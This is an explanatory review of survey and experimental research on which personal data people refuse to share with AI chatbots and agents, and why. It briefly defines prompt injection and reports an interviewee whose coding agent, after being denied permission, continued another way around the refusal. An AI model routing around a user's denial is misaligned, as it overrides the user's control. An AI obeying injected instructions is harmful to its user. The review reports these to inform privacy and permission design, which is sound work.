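# Which personal data people refuse to hand to AI, and whether their reasons hold up

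## What it means to hand personal data to an AI, and to refuse

Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a name, a bank balance, a diagnosis or a voice recording. People give it to AI systems whenever they type or talk to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, since their words usually go to the company that runs it. They give more to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user with tools (such as a web browser or a payment service) and the user's own data. Many people who use AI every week still withhold some data from it, including identity numbers, card details, their inbox and voice recordings. Whether they are right to do so depends on what they would be handing over, who would receive it, and what could happen to it afterwards.

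### Three ways of handing something over

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how agents use data with the example of booking a flight. When the user asks for a ticket, the agent picks a travel-reservation tool, works out which details the tool requires, fetches the user's name and date of birth from its memory, and pays with the user's card. For a trip abroad, the agent may also need a passport scan and access to the user's calendar to avoid clashing dates.

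Typing a name into the chat is disclosure, which means telling the AI one particular thing and knowing what it is. Connecting a calendar gives the agent standing access, which lets it read a whole store of data whenever it needs to. A user who connects the calendar to show that Thursday is free also lets the agent read Wednesday's appointment at a fertility clinic. Letting the agent pay gives it authority to act, which is permission to do something with data.

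The passport can reach an AI by more than one of these routes. A user can upload only the scan, or connect a cloud drive that holds the scan and ten years of tax returns. With the card, revealing the number and allowing spending are separate decisions, though people tend to think of them as one because the number is a credential (data that opens an account or authorises a payment). Someone can paste a card statement into a chat to ask about a strange charge without permitting any purchase, and an agent can pay through a service that never shows it the number.

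The risks differ too. A disclosed fact can leak later from wherever the company stores it. With standing access, the agent may also read or pass on more than the task requires. Wu and colleagues point out that designers often give agents unrestrained access to data and tools, which violates the security principle of least privilege, that a program should get only the access its task requires. A careless or malicious booking tool can then request a passport number for a domestic flight, which doesn't require one, and the agent may supply it. Attackers can also exploit this access through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user. An agent with authority to act can do damage even without a leak, for instance by buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week.

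*PrivacyFlow* (2026), which proposes that agents check a planned data flow before they act, distinguishes between leaks that send too much detail, reach too wide an audience, or give enough context for others to deduce the secret. An agent might send a hotel the whole passport page when the hotel needed only a name, or write the purpose of a trip in a calendar entry that colleagues can open. Even if the agent leaves the purpose out, colleagues might guess it from an entry that shows three days in a town people visit mainly for its cancer hospital, and a filter that looks for sensitive words would miss this.

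### When a no is a refusal

Wu and colleagues let people answer each request for data in one of four ways: always share; yes, but ask me next time; no, but ask me next time; or never share. Only the last counts as a refusal here, because it also rules out sharing in the future. OpenAI's menu for custom versions of ChatGPT offered only the first three options, so a record of choices made in that menu could not have shown any refusals of this kind.

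The distinction between refusing access and wanting to be asked first changes what a result appears to mean. For requests involving travel documents in a cloud drive, such as passport scans, 17.8% of the answers were "always", 56.3% were "yes, but ask", 9.6% were "no, but ask" and 16.4% were "never". It would be accurate to report that about 74% of answers let the agent have the documents, or that about 82% denied it automatic access, but neither figure shows that roughly one answer in six was "never", an outright refusal.

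People can also refuse to give an AI some of their data and still use it for the task. In *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, a review of research on why people disclose information, Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found studies that separately measured withholding information, giving false information and declining the service. The traveller can do any of these. She can type in her departure city and keep her phone's location to herself. She can invent a name for her child if the tool doesn't need the real one, though an invented passport number won't work. Or she can close the agent and book on the airline's website, which keeps her passport and card details from the agent but still gives them to the airline.

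Willingness to disclose something can depend on how much detail is shared. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 169 participants messages that revealed private information, each in nine versions that varied in detail and in how easily a reader could identify the person. One participant, asked to imagine a friend's AI agent telling a mutual friend about the participant's own recent trauma, accepted the general versions and rejected the detailed ones. A survey that asked only for a yes or no on sharing the information would have missed this distinction.

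### Contextual integrity

The most influential account of why the recipient matters comes from Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that each social setting has its own norms for gathering and passing on information, and that protecting privacy means respecting them. On this view, people can share a lot of information without losing privacy, as long as the sharing follows those norms. For example, a patient gives up no privacy by describing her symptoms to her doctor, but the doctor violates her privacy if he passes them to her employer.

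*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out the five parameters needed to describe a data flow fully: the type of data, its subject (the person it concerns), the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the data moves, such as with consent, in confidence, because the law requires it, or reciprocally. Nissenbaum illustrates reciprocity with the street camera, which lacks it. A passer-by can look back at a person on the street, but not at whoever watches the footage. This difference counts against the argument, made by defenders of the cameras, that anyone could see a passer-by in public.

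The passport shows how much can change when an agent steps in.

| Parameter | Booking on the airline's website | Booking through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Passport number | Scan of the whole page, with photograph |
| Subject | The traveller | The traveller, and anyone else whose documents are in the drive |
| Sender | The traveller | The agent |
| Recipient | The airline | The AI company, the booking tool and the airline |
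| Transmission principle | The journey requires it | Whatever the permission settings and the companies' terms allow |

Nissenbaum insists on all five parameters because people will fill the gap differently if a question omits one. "Would you share health information with an AI?" leaves out the recipient and the condition, so one respondent may picture a hospital's own system and another a free app that sells advertising. She also faults polls that ask only whether a kind of data is "sensitive". Two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin found that all five parameters affected people's judgments.

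When a new practice breaches an established norm, Nissenbaum gives the norm the benefit of the doubt, then weighs the practice by the interests of the people it affects, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality matters partly because patients who fear a leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which undermines the purpose of medicine. She concedes that critics may call her deference to established norms naive, since powerful people did much to establish them. She now also thinks the list may need a sixth entry, the use of the data, as her collaborator Anupam Datta urged. This seems a real gap for AI, because a company receives the same data from the same person whether it only answers their question or also trains a model on it.

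The theory has difficulty with both inference, which means working out an undisclosed fact from other data, and AI agents. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject the idea that AI can infer everything from everything, and argue that many impressive demonstrations rest on weak links between the data and the trait. But they accept that rules based only on the type of data run into trouble once software can derive a private fact from public ones, and that data shared in line with every norm may still be used to make an improper inference. An agent told to book a trip can draw on a work calendar, a bank account and a family's documents, each with its own norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers disagree on whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory. Its five parameters still describe well what someone is refusing, but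 they are a much weaker basis for judging the refusal where no norm has had time to form.

### The privacy calculus

The privacy calculus is a theory of how people decide whether to share data, whereas contextual integrity is about whether a flow of data is proper. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) traces the theory to Laufer and Wolfe's "calculus of behavior", in which people weigh the future risks and benefits of revealing something. In its simplest form, a person shares when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. The traveller, for example, weighs saving half an hour against the chance of a stolen card number. *LLMs for health* (2026) uses the theory to predict that people who see more benefit in a chatbot will be more willing to tell it about their health.

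The usual objection is that nobody really makes this calculation. People lack the facts, have limited time and attention, and prefer a benefit now to avoiding a vague risk later. Researchers call it the "privacy paradox" when people who say they are very concerned about privacy disclose their data anyway.

Peng and colleagues think part of the paradox comes from poor measurement. They reviewed 119 studies and found 24 in which perceived costs had no significant link to disclosure. In 16 of those, the costs and the disclosure were of different kinds, as when a researcher asks about fear of gossip and then measures what people tell a company. Among the 95 studies that did find a link, only 25 had such a mismatch. This suggests that mismatched measures can hide a link, but they can't be the whole explanation, because of the 77 studies that found a significant link between benefits and disclosure,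 34 had mismatched measures and only 20 had matching ones.

A person can also weigh the risks carefully and still decide badly because they are considering the wrong ones. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) found that participants often worried more about peers gossiping about or judging them than about what an AI system might store, infer or reuse. Presumably, people can also make the opposite mistake and refuse to share data because of a vivid but unlikely danger.

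### How researchers measure refusals

Opinion polls record stated preference, which is what people say they would do. They reach more people than other kinds of evidence but reveal less about each person. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Journalist Cheat Sheet to Understanding Polls* (2024) advises reporters to find out the exact wording and order of the questions, since earlier questions can affect later answers. For example, people who have just answered ten questions about hacking may be less willing to share a passport number. The cheat sheet also warns against quoting a margin of error for online panels that people join by choice, because nobody knows how likely each member of the public was to take part.

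These panels now also have to contend with answers written by AI. In an abstract in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the researcher Sean Westwood says he built an AI respondent to test whether surveys can still assume that a coherent answer comes from a human, and concludes that they cannot. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study found signs of machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but flagged around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific, which supplies survey participants, paid for the study and built the detector.

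In a factorial vignette study, the researcher varies several features of short imagined scenarios together, such as the type of data and the recipient, and separates the effect of each statistically. The method is good at identifying what people react to, but participants lose no real benefit by refusing to share. Peng and colleagues cite an older estimate that intentions explain only 28% of the variation in behaviour, and 71 of the 119 studies in their review measured intention or willingness, while 32 measured disclosure itself. They also cite evidence that privacy concerns reduce what people say they will share more than what they actually share. If so, surveys will tend to overstate refusal.

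Simulated permission prompts come closer to real use. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 Americans through Prolific, had them train an imaginary assistant on a purpose-built website, and asked each of them 20 permission questions. The design encouraged caution, because participants first answered questions about how much privacy mattered to them, and every permission question carried a warning that the agent or its tools might collect wrong or unnecessary data. But no real data, such as a passport, was at stake, which may have made people more willing to share it. It is hard to tell which bias was stronger, so the differences between kinds of data are more reliable than the overall rate of "never".

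Logs of real chatbot conversations show directly what people share, but not what they refuse to share. If a log contains no Social Security number, the user may be unwilling to type one or may have had no reason to, as when asking for a recipe. Researchers also have to guess whether a name in a chat belongs to the user, a friend or a fictional character, and people who let others study their chats may be less guarded than most.

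Much of the polling on this subject comes from companies that sell identity-theft protection, private browsing or fraud detection. AAPOR advises asking who paid for a poll and whether they have a "dog in the fight". These companies do, because people buy more of their products when frightened. *Covering Polls*, a handbook for journalists, describes a similar problem with political campaign polls, which may use slanted questions or an odd sample because their purpose is to help the campaign win. A vendor can also commission several questions and publish only the alarming answers. A vendor's figure can still be accurate, but it needs the exact question wording beside it, and preferably a similar result from someone with nothing to sell.

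### A yardstick for harm

To judge whether a refusal is sound, one needs an estimate of what it prevents:

*Expected harm = chance of exposure × chance of misuse once exposed × (loss − what the victim can recover)*

The preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly treats risk as a matter of likelihood and severity (*Recital 75 EU GDPR*, on privacy-regulation.eu). Two examples with invented figures show why the size of the unrecoverable loss matters. Suppose a card number has a 5% chance of exposure and, once exposed, a 10% chance of misuse. If it is misused, the thief takes $900 and the bank refunds $850, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.10 × $50, or 25 cents. Now suppose an intimate secret has the same chance of exposure and only a 1% chance of misuse, but its owner would put the loss at $20,000, none of it recoverable. The expected harm is then $10, forty times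 as much.

Financial loss is the easiest harm to count. Utrecht University's guide to data harms, *Preliminary Risk Assessment*, also lists extortion with confidential data and discrimination, for example against someone looking for a home. People can also suffer shame, often with damage to their reputation, and lose time. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) counts lost time along with victims' direct losses and health costs, on the grounds that the usual measures record only what a breach costs the company.

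According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (2023), 9% of US residents aged 16 or over were victims of identity theft in 2021. Of those victims, 59% lost money, with an average direct loss of $880, and 10% suffered severe distress. NCJA's *Nearly One Tenth of U.S. Population Were Identity Theft Victims in Year* reports that 56% spent a day or less resolving the problem. Average losses from surveys like this are probably too high, because respondents can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero.

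The same survey allows a rough estimate of the chance of misuse. NCJA's *Bureau of Justice Statistics Releases Identity Theft Data* reports that 24% of victims had received notice of a data breach in the previous year, against 11% of everyone else. Since 9% of people were victims, about 18% of those with a notice were victims (0.09 × 0.24, divided by the 12% of all people who had a notice), compared with about 8% of those without one. If breaches alone explained the gap, exposure would add about ten percentage points to a person's yearly risk. Breaches surely don't explain all of it, since people with many accounts will receive more notices and experience more fraud, and some breaches never come to light.

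The formula needs adjusting in places. IMY's *New notification of a personal data breach*, the Swedish data protection authority's page for reporting breaches, counts losing control of one's data as a risk in its own right. When a colleague happens to read a secret, the exposure is itself the harm, so the chance of misuse should be set to one. When an agent has authority to act, the chance that it does the wrong thing replaces the first two terms. A refusal also prevents only the harm that the AI would have added. Airlines, hotels and perhaps a former employer already have the traveller's passport number, and keeping it from an agent doesn't affect those copies.

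## Which categories people refuse most often

People are least willing to give an AI their Social Security number, passwords and payment details, and most willing to give it their tastes in music and film. Studies from 2025 and 2026 largely agree on these extremes but disagree about much of what falls between them, especially email and health data. Much of the disagreement comes from the questions, since some researchers asked about one item for a particular task and others asked about a whole store of data without specifying a task.

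### Single items for a particular task

The most detailed figures come from Wu and colleagues, who recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant and kept the answers of 203. To write the permission questions, they listed 21 tools, such as a banking app and a hospital booking service, and the data each tool needs. A language model then generated requests a user might make, and three of the researchers removed the duplicates, leaving 65 requests that covered eight areas of life and involved 142 types of data. In the table below, "ask next time" combines "yes, but ask me next time" with "no, but ask me next time".

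| Area | Always share | Ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 22.2% | 60.9% | 16.9% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 55.8% | 12.0% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 53.5% | 10.5% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 49.1% | 9.3% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 60.6% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 61.5% | 8.1% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 43.4% | 7.7% |
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 41.5% | 2.9% |

Most participants (68.0%) chose "never" at least once, even for data that the task needed. But even in finance, where refusals were most common, "never" made up only about one answer in six, and people mostly wanted the assistant to come back and ask. Participants who had named travel as an area where privacy worried them seem to have wanted to be consulted, since they chose both "always" (20.3% against 36.0%) and "never" (3.8% against 10.5%) less often than participants as a whole.

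The low figure for health is surprising, and the fitness and diet tools in that category don't fully explain it. When the assistant was booking a hospital appointment, 54.0% of answers were "always" and only 5.6% were "never". For a pregnancy app, 10.4% were "never", which is still lower than for banking (13.2%) or tax software (18.0%).

These averages combine items that people treat very differently. Wu and colleagues looked at the ten participants whose answers varied most within an area. In finance, these people often denied the assistant access to their Social Security number, bank account numbers and online logins, but allowed access to their tax filing status, savings goals and payment notes.

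When the task needed the item, participants withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time, work information 57.4%, passport information 54.0% and a Social Security number 46.3%. These percentages appear to include weaker refusals as well as outright ones, so the rate of outright refusal would be lower. A thief could do far more with a Social Security number than with a child's name, but people withheld the number less often, probably in part because tax software can't file a return without it, whereas many tools would work just as well with an invented name. The researchers decided which items each tool needed, and some participants may have disagreed with them.

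People disagreed most about sharing the items that could do the most damage. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the standard deviation of the answers peaks at 0.5, when people split evenly. It was 0.498 for account credentials, 0.489 for driving licence numbers and 0.485 for passport documents. For music listening history it was 0.125, which corresponds to about 98 people in 100 giving the same answer. It was 0.244 for medical test results, close to the 0.246 for film preferences. Since refusals were rare in the health questions, most people must have agreed to share their test results.

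Wu and colleagues also asked participants to select the data they thought the assistant would need for certain requests. The researchers could then compare these selections with their own list of necessary data and with what participants went on to permit.

| Needed, according to the researchers | Needed, according to the participant | Always | Yes, but ask | No, but ask | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
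| Yes | Yes | 41.8% | 47.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.1% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| No | Yes | 30.2% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| No | No | 16.6% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 41.4% |

Participants answered "never" 6.1% of the time when they and the researchers agreed that the task needed an item, and 41.4% of the time when both agreed that it didn't. This gap is much larger than the one between finance and entertainment, so a person's view of whether the data serves the task may matter more than the data's category. The table doesn't prove this, because someone who dislikes giving out her passport number may decide for that reason that the assistant doesn't need it.

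The two rows in which participants thought an item unnecessary also differ widely, at 17.7% and 41.4%. Some participants may have changed their minds when the assistant asked for an item that turned out to have an obvious use. In the third row, where participants wrongly believed that the task needed the data, they agreed to more than three-quarters of the requests. Their refusals therefore gave little protection against an assistant that made plausible requests for data it didn't need.

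### Whole stores of data

People seem to refuse much more firmly when asked to give AI ongoing access to their data. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Participants rated whether they would give chatbots access to four stores of data, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with 50 as neutral. Half the questions offered more personalised responses in return, and half offered a premium subscription, which the survey valued at $200 a month.

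| Store of data | For personalised responses | For the $200 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Chatbot history was the only data store of the four that participants would share on average, and the only one that a chatbot company already has. Offering the subscription raised the average for email by eight points and, apart from the device, hardly changed the others. That is a weak response to a $200 offer, but few participants had shown that they wanted the subscription, and it is worth less than $200 to someone who would never buy it at that price. About 72% had a free account, and only 2% subscribed to ChatGPT Pro, the plan the offer was modelled on.

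Tran and colleagues overstate their result when they write that respondents "uniformly" rejected these exchanges. When the offer was a subscription, answers about email averaged 24.7, with a standard deviation of 32.1. The standard deviation could not have exceeded about 25 if every participant had answered 50 or below, so some people must have been willing. The average also doesn't show how many of the others would have chosen "never". The researchers added these questions after registering their study plans, and they caution that the results have not passed the stricter test that registration provides.

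The survey also offered only a vague benefit, since no agent would clear a respondent's backlog of messages or find a lost booking. In Wu and colleagues' study, where the assistant had a task to do, participants chose "never" for 10.4% of the items that an email tool requested for work and 5.7% of those it requested for travel. Those requests were for particular details, such as a sender's address, and not for access to the mailbox.

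#### Why email looks both harmless and off-limits

The same 300 people rated 14 kinds of data as "highly sensitive", "sensitive" or "not sensitive". Nearly everyone (98%) called the Social Security number highly sensitive. Health and the content of text messages came next (both 68%), followed by location over time (65%), and phone conversations and "who friends are and what they like" (both 57%). For chatbot conversations, 22% chose "highly sensitive" and another 60% chose "sensitive". The content of emails came near the bottom, with 7% calling it highly sensitive, below religious views and purchasing habits. That low rating is hard to explain, because people refuse access to their email more firmly than to anything else.

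The two questions may have been about different things. Someone rating "the content of emails" may think of a typical email, such as a receipt or a newsletter. But a mailbox also holds password resets, tax documents and things other people shared in confidence, and a person can't check ten years of it before giving an AI access. If so, people can reasonably care little about most of their emails and still refuse access to all of them.

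A swap of the email and friends labels on the chart of results would fit the numbers better. Pew Research Center's *Americans Consider Certain Kinds of Data to be More Sensitive than Others* reports a 2014 survey that covered 12 of the same 14 kinds of data. In it, 52% of American adults called the content of their email "very sensitive", and 22% said so of who their friends are. Between the two surveys, the share choosing the top rating moved by less than 20 points for ten of the 12 kinds, but it fell by 45 points for email and rose by 35 for friends.

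If the labels for email and friends are swapped back, email rises by five points and friends falls by 15, which puts both in line with the rest. Email would then be among the data people consider most sensitive, and the paper's claim that people see chatbot conversations as more sensitive than email would no longer hold. The swap is still a guess, since Pew offered four answers where Tran and colleagues offered three, and the populations differ. Tran and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check whether the labels were swapped. Until someone does, the access scores are the better guide to how people feel about email.

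#### What programmers would never allow

Software practitioners have more experience than most people with agents that ask for permission, because coding agents such as Claude Code read files and run commands on their computers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The questions on permissions went only to the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission.

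Of those 107, 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% would never let it see email or other personal information. Slightly fewer, 56.1%, would never grant root access, which gives an agent full control of the machine, and 23.4% would never let it delete anything. The difference between sensitive data and email is only three people, too small to show which one practitioners guard more.

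These rates are several times higher than any of Wu and colleagues' domain averages, partly because of the wording. Calling data "sensitive" is likely to encourage refusal, and respondents had to decide for themselves what the term covered. In the interviews, practitioners ruled out passwords and access tokens, confidential company data and personal files, so some survey respondents may have been protecting their employer's secrets. The other answer combined email with all "other personal information". A coding agent also rarely needs to read its user's email, and Wu and colleagues' participants most often refused requests for data that had no bearing on the task.

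Still, the refusals are notable because these practitioners were generally relaxed about letting an agent read things. Nearly all of them (98.1%) said they were more likely to grant a permission if it was read-only. That makes sense for program code, where the main fear is that an agent will break something, but a read-only setting doesn't prevent the harm of an agent reading a private letter or a password.

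Practitioners may not always keep to these refusals. A fifth (20.6%) said they approved requests by default, and a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts presumably concern routine commands, so users could approve them and still refuse to share email. But someone who clicks "allow" all day may not notice a request they would want to refuse.

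An agent can also get around a refusal. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission systems should let users choose between denying a single action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out anything that would require the password. Today's prompts usually record a denial of the single action, although most people who say "never" probably want the broader ban.

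### Conditions that make sharing more acceptable

Tran and colleagues also tested whether people care who receives their data and for what purpose. Each of the 300 participants read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. They rated how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 ratings of each. The scenarios varied seven things at random: the recipient, its location, its purpose, which conversations it received, whether the user had consented or knew, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed. For example, an insurance company in the European Union might receive a user's conversations about health, for advertising, without the user's knowledge.

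Participants rated the average scenario 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Compared with asking for consent in advance, collecting the data without telling the user lowered appropriateness by 4.2 points and raised concern by 2.4. Leaving in identifying details lowered appropriateness by 2.0 points and raised concern by 2.3. A lack of anonymity lowered appropriateness by 1.4 points, but its effect on concern was not statistically significant.

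Nothing else made a detectable difference. Replacing a hospital with an insurance company changed the appropriateness score by 0.3 points, and replacing better service with personalised advertising changed it by 0.7. Conversations about health scored about the same as a user's conversations overall.

The paper's figures suggest that people objected mainly to collection without their knowledge, although the paper presents consent as the most important factor. Telling people about the collection without asking them scored only 0.4 of a point lower than asking in advance, well within the margin of error. Even the statistically significant effects were small. In the best-protected version of the basic scenario, an American hospital received anonymous conversations with the user's consent and with identifying details removed. That version still scored only about 41, on the inappropriate side of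 neutral.

People probably do care whether a hospital or an insurer has their conversations, since the recipient mattered in Nissenbaum and Martin's earlier studies. Tran and colleagues suggest that their participants may have objected to sharing chats with anyone, or that the scenarios may have left out the distinctions people care about.

Inattention is another possible explanation. In a pilot, the researchers made participants spend at least five seconds on each scenario, but dropped the rule because the survey took notably longer and participants liked it less. Evidently some people had been spending less than five seconds on a paragraph with seven varying details. Hurried reading would make every effect harder to detect, especially the smaller ones.

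The result for location has a separate problem, because in the published table of appropriateness scores, the rows for China and the European Union exactly repeat the rows for a big tech company and a university computer scientist. This looks like a copying error, and it means the paper has no usable figure for whether location affects appropriateness. The figures for concern don't have this error, and they also show no significant difference by location.

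All the scenarios concern what happens to conversations after a user has had them, so they don't show that people would type their symptoms into an advertiser's app as readily as into a hospital's. They suggest that once people have decided their chats shouldn't be shared, notifying them and removing names would reduce their objections only a little.

### What people charged for their data before chatbots

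Survey respondents give up nothing by calling data sensitive, so they can call everything sensitive. Economists get around this by making people trade privacy against money. Prince and Wallsten (2022), in *How much is privacy worth around the world and across platforms?*, used discrete choice surveys in the United States, Germany, Mexico, Brazil, Colombia and Argentina. In these surveys, people repeatedly choose between options that differ in which data a company may use and how much it pays them. If many people give up an extra $5 a month to keep their bank balance private, but not to keep their location private, the researcher can work out how much more they value the first. The first version of the paper dates from January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared.

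Across the six countries, people wanted the most money to share their bank balance and their fingerprint. Germans put a higher price on privacy than Americans or Latin Americans. According to TechRadar's *Tech giants should pay for sharing user info*, German Facebook users wanted $8 a month to let the company share their contact information, while Americans wanted $3.50.

The ranking of the data types varied much less than the prices. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Citizens Around the World Have Similar Data Privacy Preferences, At Least Relatively*, about 97% of the correlations between groups were positive, and they were typically close to 1, the value for perfect agreement. This is some reason to think that a ranking from American studies would hold elsewhere, even though the level of refusal would not. But the evidence is limited, because the comparison covers only six countries,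 none of them in Asia or Africa.

A thief can't spend money just by knowing the bank balance, so its place at the top suggests that people value keeping their finances private as well as keeping their money safe. A newer survey fits poorly with this. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen asked 267 American chatbot users to tick the kinds of data they would be most hesitant to share with a chatbot. While 94.8% ticked their card number, only 28.8% ticked their income.

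Differences between the questions could explain this. People in the pricing study were selling a company access to their balance only for money, whereas a chatbot user who mentions her income usually wants help with a budget or a loan. Income is also less specific than a balance, and many people have already given theirs to landlords and lenders.

### An overall ranking

The next table shows the main results side by side. The sensitivity ratings come from Tran and colleagues, and the hesitation figures come from Gumusel and colleagues. The last column uses the studies of access and permissions and gives whichever result is closest to a refusal, so its entries don't share a scale.

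| Kind of data | "Highly sensitive" | Hesitant to tell a chatbot | When an AI asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card number | – | 94.8% | – |
| Social Security number | 98% | 91.4% | Withheld 46.3% of the time when needed |
| Email | 7%, or 57% if the labels are swapped | – | 58.9% of practitioners would never grant access to email or other personal information |
| Location over time | 65% | – | – |
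| Health | 68% | 70.0% | "Never" in 7.7% of answers |
| Search or browsing history | 22% | – | Willingness 34.9 out of 100 |
| Chatbot conversations | 22% | – | Willingness 62.9 out of 100 |
| Income | – | 28.8% | – |
| Political views | 3% | 28.5% | – |
| Tastes in film, music and other media | 6% | – | "Never" in 2.9% of entertainment answers |

Credentials and government identifiers belong at the top of the ranking. They lead both lists on which they appear, and Wu and colleagues' most divided participants singled them out among the items to refuse. Phone numbers and postal addresses may rank just below, since more than 80% of Gumusel and colleagues' respondents hesitated over each, and people in the pricing study also put a high value on contact data.

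The next most often refused category is whole stores of private material, such as a mailbox or everything on a device. The evidence here is weaker because it comes from hypothetical offers to ChatGPT users and from programmers' answers. But the two groups agree on this, though they differ in almost every other way.

Health data is the hardest category to rank. About seven people in ten call it highly sensitive or hesitate to share it with a chatbot, yet in Wu and colleagues' study they refused it less often than they refused shopping data. The simplest explanation is that people object to their health data going where it shouldn't but don't mind it being used to book a doctor. If so, health data ranks high among the things people want protected but low among those they refuse to share for a medical purpose. Passports may follow a similar pattern, since more than half the answers about travel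 documents in a cloud drive were "yes, but ask me next time".

Search history and past chats rank in the middle for how often people refuse to share them, and income and opinions rank lower. Entertainment tastes rank at or near the bottom in every study that covers them.

Biometric data can't be ranked with confidence. Neither Tran and colleagues' 14 kinds of data nor Gumusel and colleagues' list includes a face, a fingerprint or a voice, and Wu and colleagues report no separate figure for any of them. The case for ranking biometrics near the top rests on the price people set on a fingerprint before 2020, but most people would be far more likely to give a chatbot a photograph or a voice recording, which many of them already post online.

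The people in all of these samples probably refuse less often than the general public does. Tran and colleagues, Salerno and colleagues, and Gumusel and colleagues recruited only people who already used AI, which leaves out anyone who refuses it altogether. Their participants were also young. The average age in the ChatGPT survey was 36, and 60.7% of Gumusel and colleagues' respondents were between 18 and 34, compared with 23.1% of the American population. In Wu and colleagues' study, younger people and people who knew AI tools well were more permissive. People under 25 chose "always" for 35.0% of requests, compared with 25.5% for those over 55.

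The wording of the question affects refusal rates more than the sample does. Depending on how researchers ask, outright refusals involving email range from 5.7% of requests to 58.9% of people. A figure for how many people "refuse to share their email with AI" therefore means little unless the reader knows the task, how much email was involved, and which answers people could choose.

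## Why people refuse

Someone who won't let an AI agent see her bank account may fear that a thief will empty it, dislike what the company could do with the records later, or feel that her spending is her own business. She may have all three reasons at once, but researchers can tell them apart by what would change her mind.

| Reason | What she thinks or wants | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
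| Fear of theft or misuse | Someone with no right to the data will get it and harm her | She agrees when the data is useless to a thief, or when her bank will cover any loss |
| Loss of control over later use | The company may reuse the data or pass it on, perhaps legally | She agrees when the company can't reuse the data, even if its security is no better |
| Distrust of the provider's motives | The company will put its own interests before hers | She accepts the same terms and security from a different provider |
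| Doubt about the AI's work | The AI will make mistakes or do things she didn't want | She also refuses tasks that involve no private data, and agrees once she has seen it work |
| A request that seems unnecessary | The task doesn't need this item | She gives the same AI the same item for a task that plainly needs it |
| Privacy for its own sake | She doesn't want others to know, whatever they would do with the information | She still refuses, or wants payment, when she expects no consequences |

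### Theft and misuse

In May 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 2,074 UK adults for its report *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*. Of these, 72% were worried about the security of the data they share. Asked to explain why in their own words, just over half of those who were worried mentioned hacking, theft or scams. Some had lost money to fraud, and others pointed to breaches at well-known companies such as Marks & Spencer.

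A similar share of the same sample (71%) worried about how businesses collect and use their data, but gave different main reasons. They said that they didn't know what businesses did with the data, that businesses sold it, or that they had no control over it. A survey with questions only about security will therefore make theft look like the main reason.

Fear of theft could explain why credentials and government identifiers are at the top of the ranking, but it doesn't easily explain why Wu and colleagues' participants guarded a child's name more than a Social Security number.

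People who fear misuse of their data may be worried about more than losing money. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 610 people. Each participant could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or give an AI three personal details and get a personalised basket worth 35 coins (50 coins were worth $1). For some participants who shared their details, the details might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins more. Others who shared their details faced a random surcharge of 30 coins instead of a leak. The financial risk was the same, so any extra reluctance in the leak groups had to come from something else.

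The result depended on how much people knew about the odds. When the researchers told people the chance of a leak or surcharge was exactly 30%, about half of each group used the AI. When they said only that it was between 10% and 50%, 56% of the surcharge group used the AI, compared with 42% of those whose attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing might leak, and 34% of those whose gender, age and income might leak. Yet the AI was still a reasonable bet, because the personalised basket was worth 26 coins on average at a 30% chance (35 − 0.3 × 30), and even at 50% it was worth 20, the same as the standard basket.

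Erlei and colleagues conclude that people avoid AI both because they value privacy and because they don't know how likely a leak is. Part of the gap, though, comes from the surcharge group, which used the AI slightly more often when the odds were vague. The stakes were also small, since a leak cost 60 cents. Still, the vague version is closer to real life, because hardly anyone who connects a mailbox to an agent knows the chance of a leak.

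### Later use and the provider's motives

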